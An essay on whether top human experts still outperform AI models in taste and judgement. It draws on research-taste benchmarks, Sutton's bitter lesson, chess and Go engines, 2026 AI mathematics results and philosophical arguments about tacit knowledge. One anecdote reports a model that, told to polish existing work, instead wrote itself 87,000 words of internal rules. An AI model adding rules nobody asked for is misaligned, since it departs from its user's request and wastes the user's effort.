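# Where top human experts still show better taste and judgement than AI, and whether it will last

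## What taste and judgement mean, and what it takes to beat the top few per cent

*Taste* is the ability to tell which of several acceptable options is better, or worth pursuing, when no rule or test settles it. *Judgement* is deciding what to do under uncertainty, including when to stop, change course or distrust a result; taste is one part of it. People have argued about both for centuries, mostly in connection with art. Large language models (AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and can write, program and carry out long tasks) have changed the argument. They now outperform most people at much professional work, but in some fields the best human practitioners still seem to choose better than any model does. The *expert edge* is the amount by which the top few per cent of human practitioners outperform the best current models on a given kind of judgement.

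Editing shows taste on a small scale. Suppose a magazine editor has two openings for the same profile, both accurate, grammatical and short enough to print. No style guide prefers either, but the editor picks one, and most readers would agree that it makes the piece better. The novelist George Saunders described something similar in Longreads' *How a Story Becomes a Hopeful Thing* (2017). He imagines a meter in his forehead, with "positive" on one side and "negative" on the other, reads the draft as a first-time reader might, and checks where the needle stands. He has no written criteria for this, which makes the skill hard to teach and harder to test. The editor uses judgement, on the other hand, to conclude that neither opening can work because the writer has profiled the wrong person, and to pull the piece the day before the deadline.

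A doctoral student might bring a supervisor five feasible experiments when the laboratory has time for one. Choosing well takes *research taste*, the skill of picking questions, ideas and experiments that will be worth the effort. The student runs the chosen experiment and reports a two per cent improvement. The supervisor shows judgement by asking, before believing the result, for a second run that changes only the random starting point (the seed), to see how much the number varies by itself. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had human experts and AI models direct machine-learning experiments that a separate AI agent programmed and ran. In the transcripts they reviewed, the strongest human participants measured this run-to-run variation in their first experiment and later discarded any single-run gain smaller than it. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment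 with a different seed.

Researchers define research taste differently. Jaffe and Sherburn include picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but their tasks fix the problem in advance, so they don't test problem-picking. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as judging what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. A model could be very good at designing experiments but bad at judging what is worth reading, so a score for "research taste" means little unless the reader knows which task produced it.

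### Producing, choosing, and noticing that everything is poor

Someone with good taste usually has three abilities that people lump together in everyday speech: producing options, choosing among them, and noticing when all of them are poor. Suppose a writer produces ten drafts whose quality follows a bell curve. A draft picked at random will, on average, be of average quality. A perfect chooser would pick the best of the ten, which on average is about 1.5 standard deviations better. (The standard deviation measures spread; on a bell curve, about two thirds of cases fall within one standard deviation of the mean.) But if the whole batch is weak, even a perfect chooser may end up with a weak draft. Someone has to recognise that none of the drafts is good enough and start again from a different idea.

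Current models seem to be better at producing ideas than at choosing among them. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments, forecast whether each would succeed, and rank them by which to run. A separate program then attempted every experiment, and three AI auditors assessed the results. The auditors judged 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, which is a respectable yield. The models' first choices matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke could not show that they were better than taking the experiment the model had written down first. Since the auditors were themselves AI models, the result depends on their having decent taste, which is part of what is in dispute.

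Noticing is harder to measure, and the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School and writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into something fun. The model first made an accurate but joyless website for a fifteen-week course with tests, then a children's game with bells to ring. Each time Mollick complained, it fixed the problem within minutes, so it was able to do better but had not noticed that it needed to. Mollick was unsure how much to blame the model and how much his vague request, and no human team attempted the same brief for comparison.

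Taste and judgement also include knowing when to stop. The same model wrote Mollick a research paper that grew to 182 pages, because it responded to each criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. In another of his tests, it built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. When he told it to stop adding worlds and polish the existing ones, it set up an internal bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026).

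### Where a model's preferences come from

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage teaches it something different about quality. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of mostly human text. To predict well, it needs a feel for style, argument and subject matter, but it doesn't need to prefer good work, because the next sentence in a dull paragraph is usually dull too.

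Afterwards, developers show the model examples of good answers, and then people compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which outputs people favour. They then use its predictions as the score in *reinforcement learning*, which means training a model by rewarding high-scoring outputs instead of having it copy examples. Human taste influences the model most directly at this stage, and it is the taste of the people who made the comparisons.

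The third source of training is *verifiable tasks*, whose results a computer can check easily and reliably, such as a formal proof or code with good tests. The answer passes or fails, so no one needs to give an opinion. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described this as the major new stage of 2025, in which models discover problem-solving strategies by themselves, such as breaking a calculation into intermediate steps. In a further passage on hsu.cy (2025), he explained that this stage absorbed so much computing power because objective rewards are hard to game, which allows a much longer run than training on examples and human preferences. Raschka noted in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that developers were then applying the technique mainly to mathematics and code.

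The training recipe therefore gives models their longest and most intensive practice on tasks whose results can be checked. This is a reason to expect them to be weaker at taste, which by definition covers cases where no such check exists. They may still learn some taste, since skills from one kind of task may carry over to another.

### How to score a judge

The most common way to test how well a judge chooses is to show them two options and ask which is better. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of such comparisons in which the judge picks the option marked as better, and guessing gives 50%. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a typical example. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and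 the researchers felt confident. A model reads both proposals and gives each a probability of being the preferred one, and the proposal with the higher probability counts as its choice.

Claude Fable 5, the best model in the test, scored 60%, or about 55 of 92 pairs. Guessing would get 46 right, and Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would get 77%, or about 71. The model's score was therefore a little over a third of the way from guessing to the human level. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way, so even the 60% is only just above what luck could produce.

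A pairwise score depends on who or what decided the right answer. Baig and colleagues used expert opinion, so expert agreement (how often one expert's choice matches another's) limits how well any judge can do. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), the better of two ideas is the one that later scored higher on a public benchmark, so an expert could be wrong too. Zhong and colleagues compared AI proposals with the papers that researchers in the same field published the following year, rather than using pairs. All pairwise tests are also limited because the judge must pick one of the two and gets no credit for seeing that both are bad.

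### Better than most professionals, worse than the best

Claims that AI outperforms professionals and claims that top experts are still ahead can both be true. Suppose that skill at some kind of judgement follows a bell curve among the people who do it for a living, and that a model is one standard deviation above the mean. The model beats 84% of them. But the top 3% start at 1.88 standard deviations above the mean and average about 2.27, so the model is 0.88 short of the group's threshold and about 1.27 short of its average.

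The curve also makes a model's progress seem to slow near the top if we measure it by how many professionals the model has overtaken, even when its skill rises at a steady rate. Climbing from the mean to one standard deviation above it takes a model past 34% of the profession, but climbing another 0.88 standard deviations takes it past only another 13%. If the model gained half a standard deviation a year, an invented figure, it would get from one standard deviation above the mean to the top 3% in under two years.

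Real skill may not fit the curve. In fields where a few people do far better work than everyone else, the upper tail is longer, so the distance to the top is greater than these numbers suggest. A single position on a curve also can't describe someone who is superb at judging experiments but poor at judging research problems.

It also matters which humans the AI is compared with. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, an average of three attempts per task, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three random attempts will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above the group's mean. That standard is well above the typical recruit, and the recruits were already a select group, with recent experience at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it is still some way below the best person in the field. Other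 tests require only work as good as one paid professional's, so passing one is weak evidence that an AI can beat the top few per cent.

### How strong and how uneven models are in late 2026

The best models can now do things that few people or teams could. Claude Fable 5.2 built an operating system from scratch that boots on a laptop, directing more than 1,000 subordinate agents over eight days, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It has also solved two open problems in theoretical physics, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. On research tasks where scores came back within minutes, Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing time (a 2.3-fold reduction, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37). Results on other work are more mixed.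 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics benchmarks in September but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators rated Fable 5's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of real freelance projects, up from a best score of 2.5% when the test first appeared. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI", meaning that it is almost as good as most experts at most computer-based intellectual work but has gaps in taste and judgement. Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its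 Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence and very low wisdom.

### Four explanations of the edge

People who accept all this still disagree about why the edge exists and how long it will last. Some argue that taste is a pattern like any other and that models will close the gap by learning it from more data, more computation and better rewards, in line with the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019. Others think taste depends on being human. In their view, human verdicts come from reactions such as an editor's boredom or a reader's grief, and a system without such reactions can only copy the verdicts.

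A different group looks at the work instead of the worker, and expects experts to keep their edge only where feedback is scarce. The economist Christian Catalini, whom Fowler (2026) quotes in *Fragments*, argues that the boundary of automation used to run between routine and non-routine work and now increasingly separates measurable from non-measurable work. The remaining view is that expert judgement was never as good as it looked, because reputations came from luck and hindsight, and that models are failing to match a standard that experts do not reliably meet either.

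More than one of these could be right, each about a different kind of work. An experiment succeeds or fails regardless of how anyone feels about it, so a model might learn to predict the result without sharing any human reactions, but the quality of a short story depends on how readers respond to it. If quick feedback is what builds taste, models should catch up with experts sooner in designing experiments than in choosing a ten-year research programme. But human experts also get little feedback on ten-year programmes, and may be worse at choosing them than they think. It is unclear whether experts' choices actually lead to better results or merely resemble their colleagues' choices. Where the skill is real, it is also unclear how much of it developers can get into a model. Some of it is recorded in drafts, reviews and published papers, but the rest may be *tacit knowledge*, which a person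 can use but cannot fully put into words.

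## The view that more learning and computation will close the gap

Developers may not need to put experts' tacit knowledge into a model. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) argued that AI researchers have wasted decades trying to do this, and that systems which work things out for themselves end up stronger. Applied to taste, his argument implies that a model with enough computing power and something to learn from would acquire the skill of a good editor or supervisor without anyone writing down what they know. There would be no particular reason for its skill to level off at that of the best human.

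### Sutton's argument

The argument starts from the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. If it halves every two years, for example, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty. But a research project lasts only a few years, so researchers plan as if the amount of computation were fixed. The obvious way to improve a program is then to give it more human knowledge. Sutton agrees that this always helps at first, and it pleases researchers to see their own understanding at work. Later the program stops improving because the hand-built parts make it harder to use the extra computation, and a rival that relies on general methods overtakes it. The two methods that matter most in his account are *search* (trying many possibilities to see where they lead) and *learning* (adjusting a system in response to data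 or experience).

Sutton's main examples are chess and Go, but he finds the same sequence in other fields. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, entrants that built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Computer vision researchers once programmed their systems to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but later replaced those methods with neural networks that learn their own features. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover such complexity.

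The lesson is generalized from four fields that have right answers, such as who won a game or which word a speaker said. Taste covers choices without such answers, so the lesson may not extend to it. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that it was an empirical observation about 70 years of history, which need not hold for the next 70.

### Chess and Go

Strong chess players often feel that one side stands better before calculating anything, and they call this intuition. A program needs a substitute because it can't follow every line of play to the end of the game. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon proposed a formula for scoring each side's position. A side gets nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. It loses half a point for each pawn with certain structural weaknesses and gains a tenth of a point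 for each legal move available. The program looks several moves ahead, assumes the opponent will reply well, and picks the move that leads to the best difference between the two totals.

Programmers spent the next decades refining such formulas with the help of masters. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined more than 100 million positions a second, and Sutton credits the victory to this search. He recalls that most computer-chess researchers were dismayed and objected that people don't play chess by brute force. But his explanation is too simple, because Deep Blue also contained a good deal of human chess judgement. Its evaluation had about 8,000 features, and grandmasters helped the team tune it. The match therefore showed how much search could add to human judgement, without showing that the judgement was useless.

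Human judgement could still improve a chess computer's play for perhaps fifteen or twenty years after a computer beat Kasparov. In 1998 he played a match in which both players could consult a computer, and in 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their win to how they managed the machines, choosing which positions to explore and which program to trust. Engines gradually improved, and by the late 2010s a player who overruled a top engine was usually making a mistake. In correspondence chess, which allows engines, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. Anyone who expects experts to direct AI systems indefinitely has to explain why the same thing won't happen in research or writing.

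Go took longer, partly because nobody could write a usable formula for judging which side was ahead. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, first learned to predict experts' moves from millions of positions in human games. It then played against itself and learned to estimate which side would win from any position. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Some commentators took its 37th move in the second game for an error. AlphaGo estimated that a human would have played the move about one time in 10,000, but its search and its estimate of the outcome favoured it, and AlphaGo won the game.

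A later DeepMind system, AlphaZero, learned chess without any human games. It started from the rules and random play, and played some 44 million games against itself in nine hours. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, it beat Stockfish, then one of the best conventional engines, winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero's advantage must have come largely from better judgement about which positions to examine and which side was better placed in them.

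### How a program learns to judge a position

AlphaZero replaced Shannon's formula with a *value function*, which takes a position and returns a number that predicts the final result. The system learns the function's weights by playing against itself, instead of having people choose them. Its first predictions are poor, but after each game it adjusts its estimate for every position in that game towards the result. Over millions of games, features that tend to come before a win start to raise the number, even if players have no name for them. The network that computes this number also suggests which moves to examine. When the search finds that some moves are better than the network expected, the network learns from the correction, and the next search starts from better suggestions.

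Waiting for the end of a game is a slow way to learn, and Sutton is best known for *temporal-difference learning*, a method that shortens the wait. He explained it to Patel with a chess example. Suppose a program estimates that it has a 50% chance of winning, then takes a piece and raises the estimate to 70%. The increase reinforces the move immediately, before the game ends. The earlier estimate V becomes V + α(V′ − V), where V′ is the later estimate and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If α is 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position goes from 50% to 52%. Sutton thinks the same mechanism could work for a goal that takes ten years, such as building a company. Each sign of progress raises the predicted chance of success, and that increase reinforces the step that led to it.

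Sutton, who plays chess, was impressed by how patiently AlphaZero sacrifices pieces for a positional advantage that helps it much later. Shannon's formula would score such a sacrifice mainly as the loss of a piece, while a human master might say that the position felt right. In chess, at least, AlphaZero uses a learned number to make the judgements that players had attributed to intuition, and it makes them better than players can.

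The learned judgement still fails in some positions. Lee won the fourth game in 2016 with a move that AlphaGo had rated very unlikely, after which the program played badly. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program that no professional could match in normal play. He did it by slowly encircling its stones in a pattern that it misjudged. Self-play had rarely produced that pattern, so the program had learned little about it.

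### Mathematics and algorithms in 2026

In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote, in a passage Willison quotes, that AI could help a researcher get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper that was correct and good. Just over a year later, AI systems were solving problems that specialists had worked on for decades.

One of these concerns the *minimum spanning tree*, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables between towns. A method from 1995 finds it in time proportional to the number of possible links, but relies on random choices. The best method without randomness, known since 2000, was slower by a factor that grows slowly with the size of the network and stays below five for any network anyone could build. The difference had no practical importance, but theorists failed to remove it for a quarter of a century,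 until Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did so in November 2026. Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they described the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute matters here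 because choosing the method is the step that would have required taste. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved, with a lot of help from AI, that the speeds can become infinite without any outside force. ABC News reported the result under the headline *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

In December an internal Claude model settled the *invariant subspace problem*. An invariant subspace is a part of a space that a motion never carries points out of, such as the axis of a spinning globe. Mathematicians had asked whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved rule for moving points) on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles make sense, has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. The model built an operator that has none. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) explains that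 the construction links larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. It uses operators that send everything to zero after enough repetitions, and adds small disturbances so that the sequence approaches a single operator on the infinite space. For *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof, which passed three separate checkers. The auditors also confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces and not the broader class of Banach spaces, where counterexamples already existed. Per Enflo, a leading specialist who had built one of those earlier counterexamples, had wrongly argued in a 2023 preprint that the answer for Hilbert spaces was yes.

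Two other results look even more like move 37. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be the same distance apart. Erdős had thought a particular arrangement was essentially the best possible, and his authority may have discouraged people from looking for a better one, according to *But Dumbo could already fly?*, an essay on the result. On a different Erdős problem, GPT-5.4 Pro found a proof that stayed within analysis. Everyone who had worked on the subject since a 1935 paper had started by moving from analysis to probability, because the step seemed so natural. In both cases the experts' sense of where to look had led them away from the answer.

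### Who chose the problem, and who judged the ideas

The main weakness in the analogy with taste is that a proof either passes the checker or fails, just as a game has a winner. Rejecting bad proofs takes almost no effort, so a system can make a great many attempts. If an editor had to publish a thousand bad openings to find one good one, most readers would soon leave.

People also chose most of the problems. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that an early version of Astra had solved ten major open problems with about $2,000 worth of computation, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI's Noam Brown added that the company had tried other major problems without success. Once people knew to ask, older models solved at least one of the ten in an ordinary chat window. They had been strong enough for some time, but nobody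 had asked them the right question. Knowing that a problem is within reach is a large part of research taste, and the older models didn't have to supply that judgement because Astra had already solved the problems.

*But Dumbo could already fly?* raises a related worry about the points in the plane, that OpenAI had probably tried many open Erdős problems before it solved this one. To use invented figures, a system with a 2% chance of solving each of 500 problems would solve about ten, and a list of only those ten would make it look much wiser than it was. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was similarly unmoved when Alpöge used Claude Fable to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a claim from 1939 about when certain functions can be reversed. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes him as saying that there are a great many polynomials, which are hard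 for people to check but not for machines.

Models have helped choose which problems to work on. *Some HEP-TH News* describes how, in 2026, Anthropic took up a physicist's public challenge to solve one of the big outstanding problems in the theory of particle collisions. Staff asked Claude which problem it was most likely to solve, then told it to keep working until it had the answer. The calculation cost one or two thousand dollars, and a specialist, Lance Dixon, validated the result. But a human had already named the kind of problem that would impress the field, so Claude only had to judge which one it could solve, which is easier than judging which problems are worth solving. It also seems to have used known methods throughout.

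People who hold this view have a good reply: the checker helps only at the end. On the way to a proof, a system has to decide which lemma to attempt, which analogy to follow and when to give up on an approach, and it has no outside test of whether a half-formed idea is promising. If a proof takes 20 steps with ten plausible options at each, there are 10²⁰ possible routes. OpenAI's 10,000 agents, working for 88 hours and trying one route a second each, would have covered about three billion of them, or one in every 30 billion. A system that finds such a proof must be rejecting nearly all the bad routes without following them, which we would call judgement in a mathematician.

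The calculation exaggerates a little, because a proof checker can confirm a lemma before the whole proof exists, a quick numerical test can rule out a false one, and many different routes may lead to a proof. Even so, the longest of the 2026 proofs are hard to explain unless the models had a good sense of which partial ideas to pursue. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on problems without special structure, is a useful example because the division of labour is clear. David Turturean of the company Physical Superintelligence built the system, set it the problem and checked the results, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026). The system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, chose the approach and had a complete proof on the third day. Its key step was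 a new inequality, obtained by pairing up strings of zeros and ones in a special way. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that AI also wrote the first draft of the paper and the formal version.

Still, a finished proof shows whether a lemma helped to prove the theorem, so a model can learn by reinforcement to predict which lemmas will help, much as AlphaZero learned to predict wins. Whether the theorem was worth the effort can't be learned from the proof. The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence that learning can produce good judgement about how to reach a fixed goal, but weak evidence that it can produce good judgement about which goals to choose. In Baig and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5, from the same family of models that refuted the Jacobian conjecture, picked the better research proposal only 60% of the time.

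A correct proof can also be a poor explanation. People had to rewrite the argument about points in the plane to make it clear. Aaronson describes on his blog how the theorist Dana Moshkovitz worked almost full time with several leading specialists and GPT-6 Astra itself to understand OpenAI's proof of another conjecture, and then gave talks on it. Part of that effort went into finding the ideas that other mathematicians would want to reuse, and a proof checker doesn't reward that work.

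### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton isn't sure that the bitter lesson supports language models, though many people cite it as the reason to expect them to keep improving. He told Patel that language models use enormous amounts of computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He objects that a model trained to predict text learns what a person would say in a situation, but not what happens as a result of saying it. Without a goal, he argues, it has no standard by which one answer is better than another.

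Sutton also said that when a problem has several acceptable solutions, nothing in the standard training method steers a network towards the one that will carry over well to new cases. Patel objected that coding models were getting better at choosing such solutions, and were producing designs that developers found more satisfying. Sutton credited this to the researchers, who keep adjusting a system until it behaves well. If he is right, some of a model's apparent taste comes from the people who tuned it.

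He allowed that mathematics is different, because a system there can have the goal of finding a proof and can work out the consequences by computation alone. The proofs of 2026 therefore don't refute him. But they count against any suggestion that a language model is the wrong place to start, since the systems that produced them were language models with further training. Patel made a similar point in a later reply, summarised by StationLM, arguing that human text may run out, as fossil fuels will, but that burning fossil fuels didn't lead civilisation to a dead end.

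Sutton had set out his alternative a few months earlier with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to training on "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates a model's proposal before anyone has tried it, because a model trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They want rewards to come from consequences. For example, someone who has eaten a cake provides a better signal than an expert who has read the recipe. Their evidence is mostly from mathematics. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by humans, generated 100 million more by trial and error, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

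A model that learns from experts' choices might come to agree with them, but to choose better than they do, it would have to learn from the results of choices, such as whether an experiment worked or readers finished a book. Silver and Sutton say the world is full of suitable signals, including sales, exam results and "likes". Some of these are poor measures of quality, since misleading headlines can also attract readers. Silver and Sutton propose using users' feedback to adjust the mix of signals over time, which would make human taste the final authority again.

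The other difficulty is that results come slowly. AlphaZero got the results of 44 million games in nine hours. A laboratory that ran 1,000 ten-year research programmes side by side would get 1,000 results in a decade. Temporal-difference learning lets a system learn from signs of progress in the meantime, but the system still needs real outcomes to learn which signs are reliable. Silver and Sutton accept that physical experience takes time, and give drug trials as an example. They also acknowledge that the methods that mastered board games didn't carry over to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards, but they expect the newer agents, which can use computers and run experiments, to handle such problems.

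### Taste as a decaying advantage

In *Taste Is Not a Moat*, the software engineer Shankar reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any new kind of learning. In business, a *moat* is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy, such as a patent. *Alpha* is the return an investor earns above the market's, and it shrinks as others discover the same strategy. Shankar thinks taste is alpha rather than a moat, because a person's judgement is valuable only to the extent that it beats a model's default output, which improves every few months.

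The argument depends on experts passing their taste to AI, which they do partly without meaning to. An expert's choices lead to work that does well, other people click on it and imitate it, and those clicks and imitations end up in the data that developers use for the next model. Experts also teach AI their taste deliberately. Shankar has an AI system show him pairs of headlines or designs and ask which he prefers and why, and after ten or fifteen rounds it writes a one-page summary of his taste to guide its later work. He also has a model do the same task as him, notes what he instinctively dislikes in its draft, and turns each reaction into an instruction. The gap between the two drafts shrinks as he does this. Such instructions capture at least some of what he couldn't previously put into words, though he is the only judge of how much.

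In most of his examples of the rising baseline, the judges were ordinary audiences. Consumers preferred AI marketing copy to professionals' work, and listeners couldn't tell AI music from human music. These results are weak evidence about the top few per cent, whose advantage may lie in differences that most listeners miss. Reports from practitioners are no more decisive. M. G. Siegler, in *Tasty AI*, quotes the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, who felt that GPT-5.3 Codex showed something like judgement when it wrote software, but Siegler still wouldn't trust AI to choose a family holiday.

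Shankar's argument is also in tension with Sutton's, because Shankar's models improve by absorbing human taste, an approach Sutton expects to level off. If both are right, imitation will bring models close to what experts preferred when the training data was collected, and only learning from consequences will take them further. Until models learn that way, an expert whose preferences keep developing could stay ahead, as an investor with a steady supply of new strategies can. Whether experts do stay ahead depends on how fast they develop new taste and how fast models absorb their existing taste, and Shankar doesn't measure either rate.

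## The view that taste depends on being human

Shankar assumes that a model can absorb an expert's taste if it sees enough of the expert's choices. Some philosophers and writers doubt that a machine can learn taste from examples, because they think taste comes from skills that nobody can explain, from having a body and feelings, or from a willingness to offend people. Others argue that a machine's choice would be worth less to us even if it were just as good, a claim that people often confuse with that doubt.

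### Skills that experts can't explain

The classic account of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) points out that a cyclist can keep his balance without knowing how, and may even have a completely wrong idea of how. We recognise a face from many details we aren't attending to. British police at the time built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but the result was still only one clue among others. If we do attend to the details, we lose the whole, as when a batsman looks at the bat instead of the ball and misses. In one experiment Polanyi cites, people saw nonsense syllables, some followed by an electric shock. They soon expected the shock at the right moments, but named the wrong syllables when questioned.

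He thinks research taste works the same way. A scientist can tell a good problem from a bad one and can feel a solution getting closer, before anyone knows what the solution is.

The argument is that experts judge a whole by relying on details they can't list, and that applying any rule extracted from their practice takes further judgement, so no set of rules can replace them. To reach a conclusion about AI, the argument also needs the premise that a machine can know only what somebody has written down as a rule.

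That was a reasonable assumption in 1962, but it is false of neural networks. A network learns to recognise faces from labelled photographs, and nobody tells it which features matter. Polanyi's own account of how people learn supports this reply. In a passage in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, he describes an apprentice who copies a master and unconsciously picks up rules that the master himself doesn't know. If an apprentice can do that, a skill can be learned even though it is tacit. But the apprentice has better examples to learn from than a model does. He sees the master hesitate, throw away a first attempt and start again, whereas most published work records only the final version. A model may miss part of a skill because it lacks records of this process, but developers could collect them.

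The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar argument about computers, and chess became its best-known test. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, checked the popular story that he declared computers would never play good chess and then lost to one. He did lose to a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1967, and Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, followed the heading "Computers Can't Play Chess" with "Nor Can Dreyfus". But Dreyfus had accepted in 1965 that a computer could in principle solve any problem with explicit data and rules, which includes chess.

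Dreyfus did call chess uncomputable in practice, and Martin and Williams reconstruct his reasons. A program can't follow every line of play, because there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games. Chess also has no known shortcut like the one for nim, a matchstick game in which simple arithmetic gives the winning move. The program therefore has to rely on rules of thumb, such as not giving up a queen for a pawn. These have exceptions, and Dreyfus thought that experts recognise the exceptions by seeing the position as a whole, an ability they can't turn into further rules.

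Search and rules of thumb took programs much further than Dreyfus expected. Deep Blue also used a method he hadn't considered. It stored 700,000 grandmaster games, and when a position had come up before, it gave extra credit to moves that strong players had often chosen and that had led to wins. The programmers could use the grandmasters' know-how without asking them to explain it. Martin and Williams see this as an early relative of the language model, which also learns from a record of what people did. Dreyfus may have been right that experts play by recognising patterns, but he was wrong to think that a program would need the experts to explain them, and AlphaZero later didn't need their games either.

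### Bodies and feelings

By 1988 Dreyfus had a better argument. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, accepted that neural networks might behave intelligently without following any theory of the world, but asked how a network would generalise from its examples to new cases. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 8 with 16, although 14 also fits a simple formula (n² − n + 2). Any set of examples allows many continuations, and people mostly agree on which are reasonable. The brothers suggest that a machine will share this sense of what is reasonable only if it shares our needs, desires and emotions, and has a body like ours that can get hurt. Without these, it would generalise in ways that strike us as odd. Its designers could rule out the odd answers in advance, but it would then lack common sense in any situation they hadn't foreseen.

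Language models now handle a very wide range of requests that nobody foresaw, which counts heavily against the strong version of this argument. They learn much of the shared sense of what is reasonable from text written by people with bodies, so a model that has never been hungry or bereaved can still work out that a eulogy shouldn't open with a description of the food at the reception.

A weaker version of this view may be right. The children's game that Claude Fable 5.2 made for Mollick is not what most adults would call fun. But human designers misread briefs too, and more examples might fix the problem. In mathematics, an unusual sense of what is natural can even help, as it did in GPT-5.4 Pro's Erdős proof.

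The psychologist Adam Mastroianni distinguishes two kinds of intelligence in Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* (2026). *Objective intelligence* is for problems with clear boundaries and checkable answers, such as finding the cube root of 38,126. *Subjective intelligence* is for vague problems, such as how to live a good life, where it is hard to know whether you have found an answer. Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others, which suggests a single general ability. Mastroianni objects that all such tests have right answers, so they measure only objective intelligence.

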